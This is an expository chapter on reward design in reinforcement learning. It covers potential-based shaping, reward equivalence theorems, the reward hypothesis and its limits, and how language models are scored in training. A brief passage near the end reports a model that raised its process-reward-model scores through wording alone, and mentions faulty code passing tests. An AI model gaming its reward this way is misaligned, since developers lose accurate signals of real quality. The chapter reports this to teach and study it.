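The first learner prefers cruising, as Q-learning tends to early in training. The other two prefer the stand, both by a margin of 0.2, because the potential gives them an estimate of the value of being in B from the start. A designer who can set the initial estimates therefore doesn't need to change the reward function. But setting them for every state is hard in a large neural network, where shaping may be easier.

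### Material as a potential in chess

Potential-based shaping makes it possible to give a chess program points for material without the failures of the capture function. Let Φ be the value of White's pieces minus the value of Black's, with γ = 1, and keep the result function as the original reward. Suppose White wins a knight, later loses a queen, and the game ends with no other change in material. The shaping terms are:

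- Winning the knight: 3 − 0 = +3
- Losing the queen: −6 − 3 = −9
- Reaching the end of the game: 0 − (−6) = +6

The shaping rewards in each game add up to zero, because the potential Φ is zero at the end and also at the start, when White and Black have equal material. Each game's return therefore equals its result.

The game with Legall's trap, which scored −7 under the capture function despite White's win, now comes out right:

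| Step | Material after the step | Shaping term | Result | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Nxe5 Bxd1 | −8 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 6. Bxf7+ Ke7 | −7 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 7. Nd5 mate | −7 on the board, but Φ = 0 | +7 | +1 | +8 |
| Total | | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The program still receives −8 for letting Black take the queen, which is useful information in most games. If it then wins, the reward on the last step offsets this penalty. A policy that wins less often can no longer compensate by finishing ahead on material.

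Φ must be zero at terminal states so that the final shaping term cancels the earlier ones. If Φ still counted material after the game ended, the shaping terms would add up to the final material balance. White's total would then be −7 + 1 = −6 for the trap, but 9 − 1 = 8 for getting checkmated with an extra queen.

A nonzero terminal potential can be harmless if there is only one terminal state. Klassen's goal has a potential of 9, so an agent that starts at the far end and goes straight there gets 106 instead of 97. Without discounting, every run that reaches the goal gains the same 9. With discounting, the gain would be larger for an agent that arrived sooner. If the potential were negative, the loss would be smaller for an agent that arrived later.

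The discount factor in the formula also matters. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer adds Φ(s') − Φ(s), leaving out the γ. A program that wins a queen gets 9 points at once. If the game ends 40 moves later, the program loses 9 points then, but discounted back to the capture, that loss is only 0.99⁴⁰ × 9, or about 6.02. The program keeps a net gain of nearly 3 points, which it can increase by winning material early and delaying the end. With the correct formula, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), it gets 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 points for the capture and loses 0.09 on every quiet move while it is a queen ahead. After discounting, these small losses and the final loss cancel the gain exactly.

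A designer might also reward the program with Φ itself at each step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this direct method with rewarding improvement in Φ. Under the direct method, a program that is ahead gets more reward by not finishing the game, just as it does when the reward after every move is its chance of winning.

All of this treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. If both players are learning, neither has a fixed MDP to solve, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each player has a different potential. They also proved that no other form of shaping guarantees this in every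 game. If a game has several equilibria, shaping could still influence which one the players reach.

### Which reward functions are equivalent

Ng, Harada and Russell asked which changes are safe in every environment. Skalse and colleagues fix one environment and ask for the complete set of changes that are safe there. Their Theorem 3.2 covers changes that preserve the set of optimal policies. A new reward function R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state and action,

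Σ_{s'} P(s'|s, a) [R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁, and only for those. Ψ is the optimal value function of the new task. A designer can choose any Ψ, set the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve it exactly, and make all other actions worse by any amount.

Very different reward functions can satisfy the theorem. For the taxi, let Ψ be zero in every town. One reward function that then satisfies the theorem gives 0 for waiting at the stand, −100 for cruising in A, and −1 for every other choice. Always waiting at the stand is still the only optimal policy, although the rewards no longer reflect the original profits.

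The theorem does not protect the ranking of imperfect policies. Consider two drivers who each make one mistake:

| Policy | Original value from A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise in A, stand elsewhere | 67.68 | 81.74 | 69.36 |
| Cruise in B, stand elsewhere | 48.91 | 57.25 | 50.09 |

Under the original profits, cruising in A is a minor error and cruising in B is a serious one. Under the new reward function, the driver who cruises in B scores higher from every town than the driver who cruises in A. This change in order matters because training on a large problem rarely finds an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues make the same point and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, as scaling and potential-based shaping do.

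Theorem 3.12 concerns a more demanding kind of comparison, between gambles whose outcomes are whole trajectories. A gamble might give one trajectory with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7, and its worth is the expected return. Two reward functions rank all such gambles in the same way exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by a positive constant
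- potential-based shaping in which Φ has the same value in every possible starting state
- any change to the rewards for transitions that no run from a starting state can reach

The condition on starting states is necessary because shaping lowers each return by Φ(s₀). If Φ were 0 in town A and 20 in B, trajectories from B would lose 20 relative to those from A. The ranking of policies would stay the same, since a policy doesn't affect the starting town, but someone comparing a trajectory from A with one from B might reverse their preference. S'-redistribution is not on the list because it preserves only averages over successor states, while a gamble can single out one successor.

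The theorem is the reinforcement learning version of a result in economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that consistent preferences between gambles determine a person's utilities up to multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of a constant. The return corresponds to utility. Scaling the rewards multiplies the return, and shaping with a potential that equals k in every starting state subtracts k from it.

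We can infer much less about rewards from preferences between guaranteed outcomes than from preferences between gambles. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 6 and 10. Squaring the returns gives 0, 36 and 100, which keeps the trajectories in the same order. But a guaranteed 6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 10, which averages 5, while a guaranteed 36 is worse than an even chance of 0 or 100, which averages 50. When transitions are random, almost every action is a gamble of this kind, so the distances between returns matter as well as their order.

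### Evidence from Generals.io

The theorems guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies. Whether it speeds up training enough to be worth the trouble has to be tested, and two projects on the online strategy game Generals.io reached different conclusions. In the game, two players expand their territory across a grid, most of which they cannot see, and each tries to capture the other's base. The natural reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only after hundreds of moves.

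Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent to imitate human players and then improved it through self-play. Their potential compares the two players' land, armies and castles, which produce new units. Each comparison is the logarithm of the ratio between the players, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Land and armies each have a weight of 0.3, and castles have a weight of 0.4. Because of the logarithm, having twice as much as the opponent raises the potential by the same amount that having half as much lowers it.

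The agent trained with shaping won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the agent trained by self-play without shaping. Straka and Schmid report that the agent without shaping soon spent most of its time gathering an army and launching attacks that experienced players could fend off. The agent with shaping built up its material and took fewer unnecessary risks.

The benefit looks smaller against a different opponent, the original imitation agent, which lost 73.6% of its games to the shaped agent and 68.8% to the unshaped one. Part of the 71.9% may therefore reflect how well the shaped agent's style worked against an overly aggressive opponent. The comparison also used only one agent of each kind, so it cannot show how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

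Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) ran a more careful test in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight agents from scratch, four with each reward, and kept everything else the same. The potential used only armies and land, each with a weight of 0.3, and reached its maximum of 0.6 when a player had at least 1.6 times the opponent's army and 1.3 times the land. The potential was zero at the end of the game and γ was 1, so the shaping terms cancelled, as they do in chess.

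They measured strength in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, on which a lead of 150 points corresponds to winning about 70% of games. Shaping was a slight handicap at first: the shaped agents were behind on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training. After 24 hours, at about 5,000 rounds, they led by 150 points. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90, and it varied greatly between the four pairs of runs that shared a random seed:

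| Pair | Lead of the shaped agent after 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Best for shaping | +219 |
| Second | +152 |
| Third | +2 |
| Fourth | −1 |

By then, the best agent trained only on wins and losses had a higher rating than two of the four shaped agents.

Straka and colleagues based their final agent's reward only on wins and losses, and trained it for seven days on four processors, with roughly ten times as much game experience as in the test. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the game's public server, and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. A reward at the end of each game was enough, even though training games averaged about 730 turns.

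The final agent also won 22 of 23 games against the strongest agent from the 2025 project, which had been trained with shaping, and lost the other game to a connection failure. The new agent also had a different network, a different training method and far more experience, so this result is not evidence against shaping. Straka and colleagues suspect that the advantage of shaping would keep shrinking with longer training, but they did not train a shaped agent at full scale.

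An untrained agent almost never captures a distant base by chance, so it would rarely be rewarded for winning. Straka and colleagues therefore began the final agent's training with the bases only two to six cells apart and moved them farther apart as the agent improved. They did the same in all eight test runs, so the 150-point lead is what shaping added to training that already made early wins much easier.

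## Goals that a reward function can and cannot express

Shaping and scaling require a reward function that already describes the task. A few goals cannot be written in the form R(s, a, s'), and others can be written that way only after the designer redefines the state.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed in terms of reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto state it more exactly: any goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number.

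Each part of the hypothesis restricts the goals that a reward function can express. Because the reward is one number, the designer has to put everything they care about on one scale. Because the rewards are added together, a step contributes the same amount whatever happened before it, apart from discounting. Only the expected sum counts, so the spread of possible totals makes no difference. The hypothesis does not specify what the reward may depend on. R(s, a, s') depends on a single transition, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is enough.

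Several successes support the hypothesis. Researchers have taught robots to walk with a reward proportional to their forward motion. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) cite programs that learned Go from wins alone, Atari games from the score, and robotic grasping from successful grips. They add that a single number can represent a weighted mixture of objectives or an aversion to risk, and that a person can supply the reward when nobody knows how to define the goal in advance.

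Silver and colleagues also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence. An agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a company. This hypothesis is about the abilities an agent would gain while pursuing one goal, so it could be true even if some other goals had no reward function. The successes of reinforcement learning are better evidence for Sutton's reward hypothesis, but they come from tasks with a score or an obvious measure of progress, so they tell us little about goals that lack one. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

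### A task with no reward function

A robot with two arms lifts one box in room 1 and then one box in room 2, which ends the episode. Its owner wants it to use each arm once to spread the wear. The state is the room, and the action is the arm. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for using the left and right arm in room 1, and let l₂ and r₂ be the corresponding rewards in room 2.

| Policy in rooms 1, 2 | Wanted? | Total reward |
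|---|---|---|
| Left, right | Yes | l₁ + r₂ |
| Right, left | Yes | r₁ + l₂ |
| Left, left | No | l₁ + l₂ |
| Right, right | No | r₁ + r₂ |

The totals of the two good policies add up to l₁ + r₁ + l₂ + r₂, and so do the totals of the two bad ones. If both good policies scored higher than both bad ones, the first sum would be larger, which is impossible. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies l₂ and r₂ by the same factor.

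Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a two-state example with this structure to prove that some sets of acceptable policies have no reward function that makes them, and only them, optimal. They prove the same for rankings of policies and of trajectories. In an environment with only one state, however, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works, so Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, overstate the result when they say it holds for any finite environment.

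*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal ones under a reward function. Each state must have a list of best actions, and every policy that chooses only from those lists must be optimal. If both arms are on the list in both rooms, then left-left and right-right are optimal too. For the same reason, a reward function can't express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, since an agent that picks north in one cell and east in the next would also be optimal.

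A reward function also cannot make random behaviour the only optimum. Against a fixed opponent, the expected reward for playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is the average of the expected rewards for always playing each one, so at least one of those three choices does at least as well as the random mix.

The owner of the two-armed robot could simply settle for one of the good policies. With l₁ = r₂ = 1 and the other rewards at 0, left-right scores 2, the two bad policies score 1 each, and right-left scores 0. If right-right were the only bad policy, a reward of 1 for each use of the left arm would put it last, although the three good policies would not all score the same. Abel and colleagues tested how often a reward function can put every good policy above every bad one, both with and without requiring the good policies to tie. They used 200 random sets of good policies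 for each setting of some small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Suitable reward functions were rarer when the good policies had to tie, and also when the good policies differed more from one another.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a person's preferences must be like for a reward function to represent them. The preferences are between gambles whose outcomes are whole histories. One policy counts as better than another if, from some step onward, the person always prefers the histories it tends to produce. A reward function then exists exactly when the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and one more:

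| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C keeps their order | Preferring an apple to a banana, but a coin toss for a banana or chocolate to one for an apple or chocolate |
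| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing every chance of C, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same transition before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 | Wanting whichever arm the robot did not use last time |

Continuity is easy to meet when every outcome can be traded off against the others. With the recycling robot's rewards, let A be three cans (+3), B two cans (+2), and C a rescue (−3). A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is worth as much as B when 3p − 3(1 − p) = 2, so p is 5/6. The owner should be indifferent between two cans for certain and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of three cans and a 1/6 chance of a rescue.

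Bowling and colleagues define strength of preference through gambles instead of numerical scores. Take a transition t and two futures, A and B. One gamble gives t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B alone. The other gives t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A alone. Their axiom requires the person to find the two gambles equally good.

Suppose a taxi trip t gives a reward of 2, a good evening A is worth 100, a poor evening B is worth 20, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Then t followed by A is worth 2 + 0.5 × 100 = 52, and t followed by B is worth 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12. A gamble with a 2/3 chance of t followed by A and a 1/3 chance of B alone is worth 52 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3 = 41.33. A gamble with a 2/3 chance of t followed by B and a 1/3 chance of A alone is worth the same amount, 12 × 2/3 + 100 × 1/3 = 41.33.

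The two-armed robot fails this test. Its owner prefers a right lift in room 2 after a left lift in room 1, but a left lift after a right one. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove it but never reverse it, so no γ can represent both preferences.

The proof that the axioms are sufficient is short. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the first four give every history h a utility u(h), whose expected value ranks the gambles, and the empty history can have a utility of zero. In utilities, the fifth axiom becomes

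u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

If B is the empty history, then u(t, B) is just the utility of the single transition t. Calling this number R(t) gives

u(t, A) = R(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the backward rule for calculating a return. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had derived the same form from the simpler condition that a shared past never changes which of two futures is better. Their multiplier on the future can exceed 1.

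The factor γ(t) can vary between transitions, whereas an ordinary MDP has one discount factor for all of them. For example, a taxi driver who discounted by the minute would need a smaller γ(t) for a longer trip. Preferences fit an MDP with a single discount factor only if the fifth axiom holds with the same γ for every transition.

Psychologists have repeatedly found in experiments that people's choices violate the older axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from behaving consistently in pursuit of it. This reply defends the theorem, but a designer who learns a reward function from people's choices must still infer it from inconsistent behaviour.

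### Goals that depend on the past

The first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is then the amount the step adds to the utility of the history so far. The two-armed robot gets a reward of 1 for the second lift if it uses the other arm, and 0 otherwise.

A full history is too long to store, but most goals need only a little of it. A reward machine, an idea that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps a small number of modes. Each event produces a reward and may switch the mode:

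| Mode | Arm used | Reward | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lift yet | Left | 0 | Left used |
| No lift yet | Right | 0 | Right used |
| Left used | Left | 0 | Finished |
| Left used | Right | 1 | Finished |
| Right used | Left | 1 | Finished |
| Right used | Right | 0 | Finished |

The good policies now score 1 and the bad ones 0. Adding the mode to the state makes the reward depend only on the current transition again. Adding a record of earlier visits would likewise allow a first-visit bonus in the maze.

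Adding modes enlarges the state space. Moving in one direction across a grid of 100 cells takes four modes, one for each possible first direction, so there are up to 400 combinations of cell and mode, plus the start. Some goals need more memory than any finite machine has. To use both arms equally often forever, the robot would have to track how many more times it had used one arm than the other, and that number could grow without limit.

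If the state may contain the entire past, a reward function can represent any preferences that satisfy the four older axioms. Defenders of the reward hypothesis can therefore treat these limits as a matter of describing the state properly, but the hypothesis then adds little to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer might not be able to compute such a reward. The fifth axiom therefore matters most in practice, where a designer can use it to check whether the chosen state records enough of the past.

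### Absolute priorities

Memory does not help an owner who refuses to accept any risk of injuring a person for any number of cans. Let A be fifty cans, B one can, and C an injury. A mixture of A and C is worse than B if it contains any chance of C, and better than B if it contains none. No mixture is exactly as good as B, so the owner's preferences violate continuity.

Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still have utilities, but that these may be lists of numbers. The lists are compared in lexicographic order, like words in a dictionary, so later entries matter only when the earlier ones are tied. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends the result to sequences of events and shows that two entries are enough when there is one kind of intolerable outcome. A safe outcome has the utility (0, u),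 where u is its ordinary utility, and an unsafe one has (−1, 0).

Suppose one route has a one in 1,000 chance of an injury and otherwise yields fifty cans, while another is safe and yields one can. Their expected utilities are (−0.001, 49.95) and (0, 1), so the safe route ranks higher because its first entry is larger. A single reward with a penalty for injuries gives the same ranking only if the penalty is above 48,950. If the risk is one in a million, the penalty must be about 49 million. No finite penalty is large enough for every risk, just as no finite bonus for winning puts every pair of chess policies in the right order.

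In a known, finite environment, a large enough penalty ensures that the optimal policies are safe, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that an ordinary reward may then be sufficient. They also prove that, with discounting, lexicographic rewards are like ordinary ones in that some policy without random choices is optimal from every starting state.

Under a strict priority, however, a difference in risk of one in a billion would outweigh any number of cans. The second entry would matter only when two risks were exactly equal, which estimated risks almost never are. Since almost everything a robot does carries some risk, it would probably stay at its base. Wray and colleagues avoided this in 2015 by allowing some slack in each objective, which permits limited trade-offs. Shakerinava and colleagues describe lexicographic objectives as appropriate only where no trade-off is acceptable, and suggest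 that such cases may be uncommon.

### Risk and other ways of combining rewards

A cautious taxi driver might value a day's earnings by their square root, so that the first dollar adds 1 and the second adds only about 0.41. If the state includes the day's total so far, the reward for each trip can be the increase in the square root, and maximizing the expected sum of rewards produces the cautious behaviour. Rewards can therefore express an aversion to risk, as Silver and colleagues claim, although the state may need to include more information.

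Bowling and colleagues give an example of a goal that penalizes variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is the mean total reward minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, and scores 1. The best policy therefore has to remember the first reward.

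Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to γ-indifference and solve it by adding memory, which allows a reward function to make this policy optimal. But a penalty on variance also violates independence. An even chance of 0 or 2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2. The rule therefore ranks this gamble below a certain 0, even though it ranks 2 above 0. Few people would want that ranking, and no reward function can reproduce it.

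Another approach is to keep the rewards and change how they combine. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts standard learning methods to maximize summaries of a reward sequence other than its sum, such as its highest or lowest value. The sequence 3, 3, 3 has a larger sum than 0, 8, 0 but a lower maximum. A chemist looking for one good drug cares about the highest reward, and the designer of a self-driving car may care about the lowest.

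Like the sum, the discounted maximum has a backward rule:

max_γ(r₁, r₂, r₃, …) = max(r₁, γ max_γ(r₂, r₃, …))

When outcomes are random, taking the maximum before the expectation can give a different result from taking it after. Suppose the agent has a reward of 4 and will next receive 0 or 10 with equal probability. The expected maximum is (4 + 10)/2 = 7, but the maximum of 4 and the expected next reward is 5. Tang and colleagues point out that an early method treated the two as the same. Their method also handles summaries of the rewards that need more than one running number. For an average, it keeps the count and the sum and divides at the end.

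Some of these objectives still fit the reward hypothesis. For example, an undiscounted maximum becomes an ordinary sum if the state records the best reward so far and the agent earns only the amount by which each new reward exceeds that record. By changing how rewards are summarized, the designer can avoid enlarging the state in this way and keep rewards that already have a natural meaning.

### Several objectives at once

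An autonomous taxi should be safe and punctual and use little energy. The usual way to fit several objectives into a single reward is to give each one a weight, as the robot arm's designer did for jerky motion, but weights cannot express every reasonable combination.

The two-armed robot shows why. Suppose the reward function gives each left lift a weight of w and each right lift a weight of v. The left-left policy scores 2w, the right-right policy scores 2v, and the good policies, which use each arm once, score w + v. That is always halfway between the other two scores, so no choice of weights makes the good policies score higher than both bad ones. But if the designer keeps the two counts separate and requires at least one of each, the good policies pass with (1, 1), and the bad ones fail with (2, 0) and (0, 2).

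*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies rewards with several numbers instead of one. According to Bowling and colleagues, this line of work proved that such rewards can mark off sets of policies that a single reward cannot. This extra power breaks at least one of the axioms. For example, if the requirement applies to expected counts, a robot that tosses a coin between left-left and right-right also passes because it averages one lift per arm, even though it never spreads the wear within a run.

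A constrained MDP uses several rewards in a similar way, maximizing one while keeping others within limits. Suppose the owner of the recycling robot wants as many cans as possible with a rescue on at most 10% of shifts, and has two plans:

- Plan A: one can on average and no rescues
- Plan B: three cans on average and a rescue on 20% of shifts

Plan A is better because plan B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot at its base on half of its shifts. If it follows plan B on the other half, it needs a rescue on 10% of all shifts, which is within the limit, and collects 1.5 cans per shift on average. If it follows plan A instead, it collects only 0.5, so plan B is now better. Mixing each plan with the same alternative has reversed their order, which violates independence.

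Bowling and colleagues object that what an agent should do after one course of events should not depend on others that never happened. Once the coin flip has determined that the robot goes out, plan B still carries a 20% chance of a rescue. The objection is persuasive for a single robot on a single day, but it is weaker for a fleet in which half the robots actually stay at base, where a limit on the average is a sensible way to share a rescue crew.

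Without the coin toss, the owner does best by using each plan on half the shifts, which gives an average of two cans and a 10% rescue rate. A single reward cannot make this mixture the only best choice. If the penalty for a rescue is less than the reward for 10 cans, plan B alone scores highest, and if it is more, plan A does. If the two are equal, both plans and all their mixtures tie.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is a reply to Silver and colleagues. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, it argues that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. The examples here support the narrower conclusion that a single number is enough when the designer accepts a fixed rate of exchange between objectives, but not when the goal is a limit, a balance or an absolute priority.

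### What a reward of 7 means

A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Abel and Ho compare rewards to a language's syntax, the form of its expressions, and preferences between policies to its semantics, what those expressions mean. In this analogy, two reward functions that produce the same preferences mean the same thing, as two differently worded sentences can. Potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the goal they express.

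On this view, a designer chooses a language for expressing goals as well as the reward values. Abel and Ho compare eleven such languages, including ordinary rewards, lexicographic rewards and temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. They rate most of them as more expressive than ordinary rewards. But ordinary rewards are easy to compute with, because the Bellman equation breaks a long problem into single steps.

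A designer can also start from preferences between policies and look for rewards that fit them, using a method from Abel and colleagues. A policy's score is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The score is therefore linear in the rewards, so requiring one policy to score higher than another gives a linear inequality. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

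One test of the method used a grid of four by three cells with a goal, a fire and a floor on which the agent often slips sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they required the agent to move at right angles to the risky direction and rely on slipping to make progress. Q-learning soon found one of these policies with the calculated rewards, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

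The calculation requires the transition probabilities, and its answer may not hold in another environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both.

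## How language models are scored during training

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After it has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the answers it writes. To set that reward, they have to express how good an answer is as a single number.

### Text as a Markov decision process

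The state s is the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The action a is the next token, and the successor s' is the same text with that token added. An answer ends when the model picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, write the reward function as

R(s, a, s') = r(s') if s' is terminal, and 0 otherwise

Here r(s') is the score of the finished text. The discount factor is 1, so the return of an answer is simply its score. If each word were one token, a correct answer to "What is 17 + 25?" would look like this:

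| State s | Action a | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is 17 + 25? | It's | 0 |
| What is 17 + 25? It's | 42 | 0 |
| What is 17 + 25? It's 42 | End token | 1 |

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the state has to contain the whole text, because the latest token alone does not contain enough of the history. For example, a reader cannot tell from the word "It's" what the question was.

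The state and the action determine the next state, so R(s, a, s') reduces to R(s, a). All the randomness comes from the policy, which is the language model. Treating the whole answer as a single action instead gives what *CPGD* (2025) calls the response-level MDP. An episode then lasts one step and has the same return, but this version cannot represent which part of an answer earned the score.

The next state is no longer certain once a model can run commands on a computer, because the commands' output becomes part of the text. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) reran the commands from 640 partly completed tasks. Every command gave the same output as before in only 219 of them. In the rest, some output changed with the time, the network or chance. A reward that depends on such output needs the long form R(s, a, s'). The state must also include the computer's files, since they affect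 what later commands do.

### Scores before the end

The value of a half-written answer is the average final score over the ways the model might finish it. Chen and colleagues estimated this value for about 5,000 half-written answers to maths problems by having a model finish each one 20 times. If 15 of the 20 endings are correct, the estimate is 0.75.

They then tested estimates that take less computation against these. The average score of all answers to the same problem had a mean error of 0.164. A separate network trained to predict values was off by 0.152 to 0.169, little or no improvement. Grouping answers that had reached the same intermediate numbers reduced the error to 0.136, but did not help on science questions, where numbers are a poorer sign of progress.

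Other systems also reward intermediate steps. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and *TDRM* (2025) combines such scores with a reward for the final result. For models that use tools, PivotRL rewards individual actions, mainly by having another model judge whether each one is equivalent to the action in a recorded demonstration.

Scoring each step gives a model more frequent feedback, but any mistake in the scores becomes part of the goal, as when a chess agent gets points for captures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a model learned to get higher scores from a process reward model. When the researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain disappeared, which showed that much of it had depended on wording.

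### Programs that check answers

The score r usually comes from one of three sources:

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | An answer and a reference answer, or code and tests | Usually 1 or 0 | Rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format, or accepting faulty code that the tests miss |
| Reward model | A prompt and a finished answer | Any real number | Scoring the worse of two answers higher |
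| Grading model | A prompt, an answer and a list of criteria | Points for the criteria met | Giving credit for criteria the answer does not meet |

For a maths problem, the program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, at least 99% of the answers that such programs accepted were correct. But the programs accepted only 86 to 93% of correct maths answers on average, and only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

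Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, investigated why checkers reject correct answers by rewriting thousands of reference answers without changing their meaning. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end could be enough for it to mark a correct answer wrong. Models produce these variants less often than the test did, so the figures do not directly measure how much reward is lost in training.

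One checker also accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000.

Tests of computer code tend to err by accepting wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, an automated search found a known-wrong fix that passed the tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the general problem that passing a check shows only that the check found no fault, while failing it is evidence that the answer is wrong. Even a computer-checked proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem.

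### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Many requests have no reference answer. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. In such cases, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They then train a reward model to predict the choices, usually with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

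P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Once trained, the reward model can score new answers without further human input.

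Ai2's benchmark *RewardBench* (2024) counts a success when a reward model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. One large reward model scores 95.0% on it, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Scores average about 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), which has harder questions and a different format. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model must now pick the best of four answers, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%.

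Researchers disagree about how well such accuracy predicts the results of training. The published version of *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) reports a high correlation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites several studies that found a poor one, and argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training while others do a lot. For preferences that vary from person to person, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the performance of models trained using those reward models. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement.

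Human choices are also an imperfect guide. Lambert notes that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, and that the way a screen displays the options influences which one they choose.

### What comparisons can reveal about the reward

Skalse and colleagues work out how much of R(s, a, s') an unlimited number of comparisons would reveal. They use the Bradley–Terry formula with returns as the scores:

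P(ζ₂ preferred to ζ₁) = exp(βG(ζ₂)) / [exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))]

ζ₁ and ζ₂ are two pieces of behaviour, G is the return, and β sets how reliably people choose the better piece.

Comparisons between possible pieces of any length determine the reward for every transition that can occur (Theorem 3.8), because people can compare a single transition with an empty piece, whose return is zero. If β is 1 and people prefer the transition to the empty piece 73% of the time, its reward must be 1, because e/(1 + e) is 0.73.

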